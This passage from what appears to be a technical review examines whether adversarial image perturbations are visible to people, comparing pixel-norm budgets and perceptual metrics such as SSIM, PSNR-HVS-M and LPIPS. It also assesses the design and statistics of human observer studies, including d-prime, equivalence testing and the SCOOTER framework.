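A researcher can accept all these failures and still use norm budgets, because a threat model defines what an attacker is allowed to do and mainly needs to be reproducible. Duhme and colleagues note that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at examples. They prefer a consistent rule, so for each norm, network and data set they choose the ε that reduces accuracy to a third of its normal level.

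CUDA shows why a common limit is useful. The original method had no fixed limit, and in tests by Huang and colleagues it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 21.9%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tested a version limited to 8/255, and accuracy was 87.5%, close to the 91.5% after training on clean images. The experiments used different training settings, but much of CUDA's apparent strength probably came from changing the images more.

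Borji argues that a classifier should withstand visible changes too, because in many systems nobody is checking the pictures. A failure within 8/255 therefore counts in a robustness test whether or not people can see the perturbation. This argument supports using the budget as a test condition, but it doesn't show that the perturbation is invisible. An owner who poisons a portfolio cares how the pictures look, so a paper that claims imperceptibility needs evidence from viewers as well as a budget.

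Perturbation budgets can also use perceptual metrics instead of pixel norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets its limit in LPIPS, and *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) develops robustness proofs for the same metric. A nearest-prototype classifier gives a picture the label of the closest stored example. If the closest example with the right label is at a distance of 3 and the closest with a wrong label is at 7, a perturbation smaller than 2 cannot change the answer, because it changes each distance by less than 2 and the example with the right label stays closer. The argument works for LPIPS because the metric is a straight-line distance between two lists of network responses. Such a proof reflects what people see only to the extent that LPIPS matches human perception.

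## Perceptual metrics and how well they predict visibility

A perceptual metric compares an altered picture with the original and estimates how different the two look to people. Unlike a pixel norm, it can account for how the changes are arranged and the image content beneath them. In tests on people, the better metrics predict visibility more accurately than the l-infinity norm, but their advantage over PSNR and the l2 norm depends on which perturbations the researchers compare. Most metrics don't account for the screen or the viewing distance, so a good score doesn't establish that a perturbation is invisible.

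### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures through a small window that slides across them. At each position it uses the mean pixel value in each picture (μₓ and μᵧ), the standard deviations (σₓ and σᵧ) and the covariance σₓᵧ, which is high when both pictures get lighter and darker in the same places:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

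Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all window positions. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by very small numbers. With the settings in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021), C₁ is (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ is (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5.

Suppose an owner adds white noise of 4.6 steps RMS, the strength of the autoregressive poisons, to a patch with standard deviation σ. On average, the noise leaves the mean and the covariance unchanged and adds 4.6² = 21.2 to the variance of the altered patch. The formula reduces to

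SSIM = (2σ² + 58.5) / (2σ² + 58.5 + 21.2)

In the sky of the earlier example, where σ is 2 steps, the score is 0.76. In the gravel, where σ is 20, it is 0.98. The same noise lowers the score ten times as much in the sky as in the gravel. Noise in the gravel would have to be 3.6 times as strong as in the sky to get the same score. Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers could tolerate 5.5 times as much, so SSIM's adjustment for texture is in the right direction but too small.

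The metric accounts for scale less well. Noise that varies over distances much larger than the window mainly shifts the local mean, and shifting a mid-grey patch by 4.6 steps lowers the score by less than 0.001. The next table compares white noise with smooth stripes of the same RMS size, using a 7 × 7 pixel window.

| Patch | White noise | Stripes 20 pixels per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sky (σ = 2) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
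| Gravel (σ = 20) | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On the monitor with 30 pixels per degree, these stripes have a spatial frequency of 1.5 cycles per degree. By both sensitivity curves, they should be easier to see than white noise, but SSIM gives them a better score than the noise.

SSIM also fails when one sample of a texture replaces another. Replacing a gravel texture with an independent sample of the same gravel reduces the covariance to zero and the score to 0.07, although a casual viewer would see gravel in both pictures. *SNIC* (2025) reports the same failure with real cameras. SSIM between pairs of noisy photographs of the same scene fell to nearly zero at high sensor sensitivity because the grain differed between shots.

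### PSNR-HVS-M

PSNR-HVS-M adds contrast sensitivity and masking to PSNR (HVS stands for "human visual system" and M for "masking"). Ponomarenko, Silvestri and colleagues, in *On Between-Coefficient Contrast Masking of DCT Basis Functions*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Cut both pictures into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and write the difference between matching blocks as a sum of cosine waves.
2. Reduce the strength of each wave by an allowance for masking, and set it to zero if it falls within the allowance.
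3. Weight the remainder by the eye's sensitivity at each frequency, and convert the mean square to decibels as in PSNR.

The allowance depends on the weighted energy of the block,

E(X) = Σ Cᵢⱼ·Xᵢⱼ²

where Xᵢⱼ is the strength of a wave and Cᵢⱼ its weight, taken from a table used in JPEG compression. The weight is 1 for stripes with one cycle every eight pixels and only 0.01 for the finest checkerboard. According to the model, people can't tell two blocks apart if the energy of their difference is less than a sixteenth of the energy of the busier block. For noise with the same spectrum as the texture beneath it, this means up to a quarter of the texture's RMS size, or 5 steps in the gravel and half a step in the sky.

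A sharp edge has a lot of energy but hides little noise, so the model compares the variance of the whole block with the variance of its four quarters. If a block is black on the left and white on the right, each quarter is uniform, so the allowance for masking drops to zero.

The metric's original paper illustrates it with a noisy version of Baboon, a standard test photograph of a mandrill with dense fur. The last column gives the noise strength at which ordinary PSNR would equal each score.

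| Measure | Score | Equivalent noise |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 26.18 dB | 12.5 steps |
| With frequency weighting | 34.43 dB | 4.8 steps |
| With masking added | 51.67 dB | 0.7 steps |

They placed the noise according to their own model, so the final score is a prediction, not independent evidence that the noise is invisible. Readers can compare the two pictures on the *PSNR-HVS-M download page*.

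The creators also ran a test with 155 people in Finland, Italy and Ukraine. They added white or low-pass correlated noise to one artificial picture, either evenly, mostly in areas that mask noise well or mostly in areas that mask it poorly. Participants repeatedly chose which of two noisy versions was closer to the original. These are the results for the weakest noise, where all six versions had a PSNR of about 28.6 decibels:

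| Noise | Where it is strongest | SSIM | PSNR-HVS-M | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Everywhere | 0.80 | 33.2 dB | 3.6 |
| White | Busy areas | 0.91 | 35.5 dB | 1.6 |
| White | Plain areas | 0.76 | 30.6 dB | 6.7 |
| Correlated | Everywhere | 0.82 | 26.7 dB | 12.7 |
| Correlated | Busy areas | 0.93 | 32.5 dB | 5.3 |
| Correlated | Plain areas | 0.79 | 25.3 dB | 13.0 |

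This experiment is close to the direct test missing from the work on attacks, because it varies correlation and placement separately at equal energy. Correlation made the noise look worse in either placement. Moving correlated noise into busy areas recovered most of the lost quality, but evenly spread white noise still ranked higher. People even preferred evenly spread white noise at 26.1 decibels to evenly spread correlated noise at 28.6 decibels, which had little more than half the energy.

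SSIM gave correlated noise a slightly better score than white noise in all three placements, the opposite of what people chose. Over all 18 versions, its rank correlation with people's choices was 0.41, compared with 0.54 for PSNR, 0.90 for PSNR with frequency weighting and 0.98 for PSNR-HVS-M. The last figure probably overstates how well PSNR-HVS-M predicts people's choices in general, because the test used a single picture and varied the two effects that the metric's creators had built into it. The noise was also well above threshold, so the ranking is weak evidence of which version people would detect first.

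The best argument for texture-like noise is that a picture best hides noise that resembles it, but neither SSIM nor PSNR-HVS-M models this effect. In SSIM, any variance in the window raises the tolerance for noise, and in PSNR-HVS-M, any frequency component in the block helps mask all the others. Under both metrics, vertical stripes therefore hide horizontal noise as well as vertical noise of the same strength. PSNR-HVS-M also assumes a fixed viewing distance, because its JPEG weights are tied to frequencies in cycles per pixel.

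### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) replaces hand-written rules with the internal responses of an image classifier. It runs both pictures through the same network and records the responses of each layer. At every position, a layer gives a list of numbers, one for each of its filters. LPIPS scales each list to length one, corrects for the size of the layer and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The distance between two pictures is then

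d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version also weights the filters to fit people's judgements of similarity. The version in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* leaves these weights out.

The scaling step can produce something like masking. For example, a layer might have two filters, where the picture produces a response only in the first and the perturbation adds a response of 1 in the second. If the first response is 1, the scaled list moves by 0.77. If it is 10, as it might be over strong texture, the list moves by only 0.10. This resembles the divisive normalisation in models of the visual cortex, although LPIPS was not designed to imitate it.

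How LPIPS weights coarse and fine noise depends on what its network learned, so no simple formula describes it. Researchers have to measure the weighting by feeding test patterns to the network.

### Models that need a viewing distance

Visual difference predictors such as HDR-VDP estimate whether people would notice a difference at all. They model the light that reaches the eye, so the user has to convert pixel values to candelas per square metre and specify the pixels per degree. According to *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025), earlier versions of HDR-VDP use a contrast sensitivity model that covers all light levels, and estimate how likely an average observer is to see a difference.

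The model's prediction changes if the viewer moves from 43 to 86 centimetres away, while PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS stay the same. This helps in a laboratory, but an owner who publishes a picture online doesn't know what screens people will use. The owner could run the model for several likely screens and for an enlarged picture, then use the least favourable result.

Testing such a model requires thresholds measured under known conditions. *Distortions in complex images*, a data set from the HDR-VDP project, provides them for white noise, gratings, blur and JPEG artefacts in small parts of photographs. Observers saw four pictures side by side and picked out the distorted one. For each threshold, the data set lists the viewing distance (90 centimetres), the resolution (60 pixels per degree) and the picture's average luminance. The researchers tested several distortions on both rock and sky in one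 photograph, and on a baby's forehead and cap in another.

### Metrics as observers

Comparing a metric with ratings of photographs shows whether it works, but seldom why. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 34 metrics using classic vision experiments. They gave each metric a plain grey picture and the same picture with a faint striped patch, and varied the width and contrast of the stripes. To test masking, they placed the patch on a grating or on noise.

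Each metric's score is the correlation between its output and contrast, with contrast set at several multiples of the human threshold and expressed as those multiples. A score of 1 means the output rises in step with visibility under all the conditions tested.

| Metric | Plain background | On a grating | On noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
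| LPIPS, AlexNet version | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

SSIM did badly on plain backgrounds because it responds most to the finest detail, as the stripe calculation suggests. Its score also changed little with the contrast of the masking pattern. The constant C₂ may be part of the reason, since it is larger than the texture's own contribution until σ exceeds about 5 steps. ColorVideoVDP had an advantage on plain backgrounds because it is built on castleCSF, which also supplied the human thresholds for that test.

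LPIPS shows the reverse pattern, doing well on masking and poorly on plain backgrounds. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much the same in 45 image-processing networks in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*. They measured the angle between a network's responses to two pictures. Some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two families of networks trained on very large image collections, matched human masking at least as well as ColorVideoVDP. None of the networks followed the human contrast sensitivity curve, and larger networks were not reliably closer to human vision.

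Cai and colleagues suggest that training photographs are full of patterns on top of other patterns, but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background. If so, network-based distances should be least reliable in clear skies and on smooth skin, where a perturbation of uniform strength is most likely to show.

A metric that scores well on masking can also be inaccurate for very faint changes. LPIPS reproduces the dip in thresholds over faint matching backgrounds, but the dip occurs at higher contrasts than in human vision. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* found that LPIPS captured masking less well than hand-built visibility models for the small changes used in watermarking.

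Stripes of equal contrast look about equally strong whatever their width, provided they are well above the visibility threshold. None of the 34 metrics reproduced this effect, called contrast constancy. Contrast constancy could explain why high-frequency noise in TID2013 scored better than white noise when it was weak and worse when it was strong. A metric that applies the threshold curve at every strength will underestimate how conspicuous strong, fine noise looks.

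### Tests on adversarial pictures

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks to 12 photographs at five strengths each. Eighteen people viewed the 360 attacked pictures beside the originals in a controlled room and rated the damage on a scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The researchers compared the average ratings with 15 quality metrics and three norms, and concluded that quality metrics are a good alternative to norms.

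Their figures support this clearly for the l-infinity norm, which had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the ratings. The l2 norm reached 0.96, higher than SSIM at 0.94. Only MAD ("most apparent distortion") did better, at 0.97. PSNR, which they count among the quality metrics, had the same rank correlation as the l2 norm because, for pictures of equal size, it is the l2 norm on a different scale.

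Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reported a more favourable result for LPIPS, using a wider mix of seven attacks that included warping the picture, changing its colours and altering its JPEG compression. Online participants saw two pictures for a second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and said whether they were the same, giving about 14,000 answers in total. Across the attacks, each at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than the l2 distance.

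Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 metrics with ratings of individual pictures and found almost no agreement. For the most consistent metric, TOPIQ, the rank correlation rarely exceeded 0.3. It was 0.46 for one recolouring attack and slightly below zero for another.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of perturbation strengths tested. Fezza and colleagues included everything from invisible changes to severely degraded images, and almost any measure that grows with the perturbation will rank those correctly. Ranking is harder near the visibility threshold, and Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor a network's responses had a constant value for just-noticeable changes.

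The mixture of perturbations matters as well. *Comparison of quality metric*, also from the HDR-VDP project, gives rank correlations with people's ratings in TID2008, first within one kind of noise and then over all 17 kinds of distortion:

| Metric | White noise only | Correlated noise only | All distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| SSIM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| HDR-VDP-2.1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

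PSNR is the best of the three as long as the structure of the noise stays the same, because more noise then looks worse, but it fails when the structure varies. All six attacks in the study by Fezza and colleagues follow the gradient of the same classifier, so they may behave almost like one kind of noise. Warping and recolouring are very different, which would explain why the l2 distance did poorly in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues.

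The 0.94 for LPIPS also comes from averages over many pictures. Averaging removes the differences between individual pictures, so a metric can rank attacks correctly and still mispredict visibility in a particular portrait.

Fazlija and colleagues had participants rate single pictures as real or modified without seeing the originals, while all 15 metrics measure the distance from the original. A recoloured wall can be far from the original and still look natural, so low correlations in this test don't mean that the metrics are bad at predicting detection.

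For comparing white and correlated noise, the most relevant tests are those that mix the two at equal energy, as the PSNR-HVS-M experiment did.

### A score is not a threshold

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a large collection of pictures altered to fool detectors of AI-generated images. They report how far the pictures differ from the originals at three l-infinity limits:

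| Limit | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

They avoid calling any of these perturbations imperceptible, since a lower distance only means less measured distortion. Others use LPIPS values as visibility thresholds. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) states that pictures are generally similar below 0.2 and that people can clearly see a difference above 0.3.

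Two results count against a universal LPIPS cut-off for visibility. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations limited to 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, and the researchers could see some of them on close inspection. Cropping two pixels from a picture and resizing it gave a higher LPIPS, 0.074, though few viewers would notice such a crop.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack at the same strength. SSIM is about 0.96 for both, but LPIPS is 0.24 for the first and 0.38 for the second. The researchers call the first "reasonably imperceptible". The RAID pictures with a limit of 16/255 have the same LPIPS as that version, but their SSIM is only 0.63. At least one of the two metrics must be a poor guide to how the perturbations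 in these pictures compare in visibility.

Averaging over the whole picture can also hide visible noise in a small area. With the SSIM values calculated above, noise over pure gravel scores 0.976. If 5% of the picture is sky, the score drops only to 0.965, even though the noise in the sky may be plain to see. Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers looked for such spots. A map of local scores, or the worst local score, would be more informative than the average.

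To turn a score into a visibility threshold, researchers would have to measure when people begin to detect similar perturbations on similar pictures, at a stated size and viewing distance, and find the score at that point. The threshold would hold only for those conditions.

### Attacks that optimise against a metric

A metric predicts visibility less reliably once an attack optimises against it. The attack searches for the most damaging perturbation that still scores well, so it tends to find visible changes that the metric underrates. For example, an attack limited by SSIM could move the perturbation's energy into stripes 20 pixels wide, which would improve the score but make the perturbation easier to see.

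Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that work within an LPIPS limit. One of them maximises

L(x′) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where L measures how wrong the classifier is, d is the LPIPS distance and ε is the limit. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until the picture complies. Both attacks were among the seven that people judged, so LPIPS tracked visibility even with them included. They were also the strongest attacks for a given level of visibility. This is encouraging for LPIPS at the strengths tested, though a longer search or a looser limit could still expose weaknesses.

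Other researchers have attacked the metrics directly. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes small perturbations that produce a large LPIPS distance between nearly identical pictures. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that a change people can't see can reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as closer to a reference. Both attacks make similar pictures score as different, while an attacker who wants to hide a perturbation needs the opposite error. They still show that the distance can change greatly when the appearance hardly changes.

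Adversarial training makes metrics harder to manipulate. *R-LPIPS* applies it to LPIPS, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds metrics from adversarially trained networks. A simpler precaution is to report metrics that the attack did not optimise. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine scores for each attack, because scores can disagree on adversarial images and an attack can exploit any one of them.

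## How human observers are tested and what the results show

People notice perturbations within the usual size limits more often than the papers' summaries suggest. In two recent studies, observers did clearly better than chance when the l-infinity limit was 8/255, and better still at 16/255. Such results are hard to compare because each study asked a different question, and some left out the controls needed to interpret the answers. None of the studies described below compared white noise with correlated noise of equal norm by asking people which picture had been altered.

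### What each kind of test measures

| Task | Meaning of "imperceptible" |
|---|---|
| Pick the altered picture, with the original present | Nobody can detect a difference |
| Label a single picture "altered" or "clean" | Nobody suspects an alteration |
| Rate a single picture from "modified" to "real" | Nobody suspects an alteration, with degrees of confidence |
| Name the object in the picture | People still recognise the content |

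A strict two-alternative forced choice with the original image present is the best test of detection, because observers can't lower their score by declining to answer. An observer who can't see the perturbation will be right about half the time by guessing.

In a "forced choice" task, observers may compare two pictures or choose between two labels for one picture. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used the second kind. Each person saw one ambiguous image at a time and chose between two labels, such as "duck" and "rabbit".

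Even carefully controlled naming tasks reveal little about visibility, because they measure how well people recognise objects despite distortion, not whether they notice the distortion. For *LAION-C* (2025), for example, 19 students with normal vision sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen, saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, and then chose one of 16 categories.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied large perturbations that leave a classifier's answer correct but make the object hard for people to recognise. Five people named the objects in small CIFAR-10 pictures and could also answer "cannot tell". They were right for 85% of clean pictures and 88% of those with a perturbation of l2 norm 1, the budget of the autoregressive (AR) poisons at this size. Accuracy fell to 63% at a norm of 5, which is an RMS change of 23 brightness steps, and to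 8% at a norm of 16. Each figure for perturbed pictures comes from 12 to 23 answers, so small differences between them mean nothing. Even so, a perturbation can be far above its detection threshold before people get worse at naming the object.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

When people judge pictures one at a time, the hit rate H is the share of altered pictures they call altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clean pictures they call altered. The hit rate alone doesn't measure how well someone can see the alterations, because a person who calls every picture altered has a hit rate of 100%.

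Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity. It assumes that every picture gives the observer some amount of evidence of tampering, which varies from picture to picture along a bell curve. The observer answers "altered" when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off. A perturbation shifts the curve upwards, and d-prime is the size of this shift in standard deviations:

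d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the value that has a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. A suspicious observer has a low cut-off, which raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged.

Suppose observers flag 42% of altered pictures. If they also flag 42% of clean ones, d′ is 0 and they can't tell the two apart. If they flag only 10% of clean ones, d′ is −0.20 + 1.28, or about 1.1. Under the same model, an observer in a two-alternative forced choice answers correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, so a d′ of 1.1 corresponds to 78% correct.

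### Single pictures at 16/255 and 8/255

The 42% in this example comes from a real study. M-Attack-V2 is an attack that makes commercial vision-language models describe a different picture from the one they receive. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports a test in which participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean pictures. The researchers stress that 58% of the altered pictures passed at 16/255. They also report how many clean pictures people labelled correctly, which gives the false-alarm rate:

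| Limit | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Predicted forced-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 | 90% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 | 73% |

Participants seldom called a picture perturbed, but when they did so at a perturbation size of 16/255, they were right about 95% of the time. The low hit rate therefore reflects their caution as well as the faintness of the pattern. They would have caught many more of the altered pictures with the same eyesight if they had required less evidence before calling a picture perturbed.

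The d′ values are approximate. A false-alarm rate of 2% is an average of only half a picture per person, and if the true rate were 4%, d′ at 16/255 would be 1.6. The calculation also uses averages over ten groups of users, whose cut-offs may have differed. Neither problem is nearly large enough to imply that the perturbation was invisible.

A second test in the same paper is similar but narrower. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255. All 40 were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed.

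| Attack | Average RMS change* | Share picked as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 steps | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 steps | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 steps | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 steps | 30% |

*Converted from the l2 figures in the paper's main comparison, which fit RMS sizes on a scale from 0 to 1.

The four shares must average 50% however visible the perturbations are. The shares rank the attacks, but the 32% for M-Attack-V2 is not a detection rate and can't be compared with the 42% from the first test.

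SSA-CWA changed the pictures slightly more than AnyAttack did, yet people picked it much less often, so the arrangement of the changes probably mattered. M-Attack-V2's changes had about one and a half times the energy of M-Attack's, and people picked the two almost equally often. With ten participants and standard deviations of 8 to 10 points, though, the test could have missed a modest difference between them.

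When a survey shows several versions of one photograph, it is harder to tell whether participants detect a perturbation or only suspect one. In the survey designed for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), each person judges 50 pictures made from ten photographs of birds, with each photograph shown clean and at perturbation limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. A participant who remembers one version can compare it with the next, as if the original were partly available. Four fifths of the pictures are altered, so a person who always answers "perturbed" would be right 80% of the time. The results therefore need separate figures for clean and altered pictures.

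### Pairs with a third answer

Some researchers show the altered picture beside the original and let people say that they see no difference. The score then depends partly on how cautious people are about reporting a difference, as it does in Winkler and Süsstrunk's experiment.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* reports a face-protection study in which 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of images at each of three perturbation limits. They could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same". They picked the altered image 88.3% of the time at 16/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255.

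The researchers describe 35% as chance level for a task with three answers and conclude that the perturbation was indistinguishable. But every pair contained one altered picture, so "the same" was never correct. A person who saw no difference and always answered "the same" would score zero, while one who guessed between the two pictures would score about 50%.

The 35% correct rate at 4/255 isn't evidence for or against invisibility, because the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were "the same" and how many were the clean picture. If they were all "the same", people were right every time they picked a picture. If they were split evenly, people picked the right picture only slightly more often than the wrong one, 35% of the time compared with 32.5%.

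The paper also converts each accuracy into a score of perceptual difference, and treats the score of −0.39 at 4/255 as confirmation that the pictures looked alike. In an ordinary two-way choice, people who couldn't tell the pictures apart would get about 50% correct, which is a score of roughly zero. A clearly negative score would mean that people could tell the pictures apart but chose the wrong one. The score is negative here because the researchers counted "the same" as an error.

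The result at 8/255 is easier to interpret because 60.8% of 780 answers were correct, well above the 50% that guessing can average at best. Many of these face perturbations were visible beside the original, even though papers on unlearnable data often call perturbations within this limit imperceptible.

In the *IAP* study, 28 observers each judged ten pairs from IAP and ten from a baseline, choosing "left", "right", "both look clean" or "both look adversarial" for each pair. IAP alters a square patch covering 14% of the picture. It searches for a location that is both textured and important to the classifier, and changes all three colour channels together to preserve the base colour. The baseline is a standard attack confined to a patch, with a limit of 16/255. Observers detected 4.2% of the IAP patches and 94.5% of the baseline patches.

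The same people judged both attacks in one session, so answering habits alone can't explain such a large gap. IAP achieved this result without a fixed limit on how much a pixel may change. Placement may not fully explain the gap, because the IAP patches may also have contained smaller changes. On ImageNet pictures altered to fool one common classifier, SSIM within the patch was 0.94 for IAP and 0.79 for the baseline.

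The 4.2% is harder to interpret than the gap. Half the pairs contained a conspicuous patch, which may have taught observers to answer "both look clean" whenever they saw nothing so obvious. If they had been forced to choose, they might have picked the correct side well over half the time. The study also included no pairs in which both pictures were clean, which would have shown how often observers reported a patch that wasn't there.

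### When observers find no difference

A small test can easily miss a visible perturbation. If observers get 25 of 50 forced choices right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. The true rate could therefore be 64%, a d′ of about 0.5. For an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points around chance, the number of answers has to be

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

This is enough for a rough estimate, but ruling out a true rate of 55% or more takes a larger sample. If the perturbation is invisible, a researcher needs about 620 answers for an 80% chance of ruling out such a rate.

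Both figures assume independent answers. Answers from one person aren't independent, because that person may have sharp eyes or sit close to the screen. If each person gives 20 answers and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from 385 to about 750. Reusing the same few photographs causes a similar problem.

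To show that two kinds of picture look alike, Fazlija and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which assumes a difference and requires the data to rule it out. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it assumes no difference, so a small or careless study can appear to confirm invisibility simply by failing to find one.

Researchers use the "two one-sided tests" procedure to check whether Δ, the average rating of untouched pictures minus that of altered ones, is within 0.2 points of zero. One test has to reject the possibility that Δ is below −0.2, and the other the possibility that it is above 0.2. With a 5% significance level for each test, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ must lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

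Suppose a study measures a gap of 0.1 points. If the standard error is 0.1, the 90% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26. The difference is not significant in an ordinary test, but the equivalence test also fails, so the study is inconclusive. If the standard error is 0.05, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18 and the pictures pass the equivalence test, although the small difference would be significant in an ordinary test.

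### SCOOTER

Fazlija and colleagues built this procedure into SCOOTER, a framework for online studies, and used it to test six attacks that don't limit the norm of the pixel changes. Three of the attacks change colours, and three redraw the picture with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The study was completed by 346 people, who each judged only one attack.

To take part, people had to pass several checks:

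- They had to read five images like those in tests for colour blindness, without a mistake.
- They had to find the modified picture in at least five of six pairs, after reading an explanation with examples.
- During the main task, they had to pass at least five of six attention checks. Some were obviously damaged pictures, and others contained written instructions to choose a certain answer.

In total, 128 people started the first experiment or received an invitation to it. Of these, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. All had said beforehand that they were not colour-blind. Across the six experiments, many of those who failed the colour test did so by naming a digit when there was none, so the test also caught careless people.

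Each participant rated 50 untouched and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The pictures were drawn at random from a large set, so participants rarely saw both versions of the same one.

| Attack | Method | Untouched pictures | Altered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
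| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The smallest gap was more than five times the margin, and every attack moved the average rating from the "real" half of the scale to the "modified" half. These results are stronger evidence that people saw a difference than the failed test alone, since a study that is too small can also fail it.

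The margin is based on how much average ratings vary between groups of participants, not on what people can see. Fazlija and colleagues drew random groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments, 50 million times for each attack. The average rating of untouched pictures varied most in the SemanticAdv experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 either side of the middle, which they rounded to 0.2. A gap inside the margin is therefore no larger than this variation between groups.

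An attack could pass this test and still leave some pictures visibly altered. If the score of one altered picture in 20 drops from +2 to −2 and the rest look untouched, the average falls by 0.2. At that rate, a photographer who publishes 200 pictures would have ten that look tampered with.

People's ratings of untouched pictures also depended on which altered pictures they saw alongside them. The ratings averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the experiments but only 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment, where the alterations were the most subtle. People in the AdvPP and ACA experiments took about 8 seconds per picture instead of 6. When alterations are hard to spot, people become suspicious of genuine photographs. Researchers therefore need to measure false alarms in the same session as hits, rather than take them from another study.

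SCOOTER is stronger evidence about its six attacks than about noise, because recolouring and redrawing leave very different traces from a faint added pattern. The classifier under attack had also been adversarially trained, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. AdvPP, the least suspicious attack, fooled that classifier with only 8% of pictures, while NCF, the most suspicious, fooled it with 92%.

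A model can't yet replace the participants. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for an estimated cost of about $5 at most per attack, compared with £215 for human participants. Its ratings roughly matched people's for the colour attacks, but for AdvPP's pictures they averaged +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's averaged −0.52.

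### Viewing conditions and observers

**Distance and zoom.** The descriptions of the M-Attack-V2 and face-protection tests give no viewing distance or displayed size. Participants in SCOOTER must use a laptop or desktop computer and are asked to set it to full brightness, but screen resolution still varies. Some participants in the duck-and-rabbit study used phones.

These differences affect fine noise most, so they can change the ranking of patterns as well as the thresholds. If half the participants can zoom in and half can't, the average result describes neither group. Researchers running online studies can reduce the problem by fixing the picture's displayed size and finding the size of a pixel on each screen, which they do by asking participants to match a bank card to an on-screen outline.

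Winkler and Süsstrunk gave observers unlimited time, while Laidlaw and colleagues showed each picture for one second. The short display represents how a visitor sees an image while scrolling past, and unlimited time represents an owner checking a file. Observers also find differences much more easily when they can flip between two versions in the same place, which makes any difference flicker, than when the pictures are side by side.

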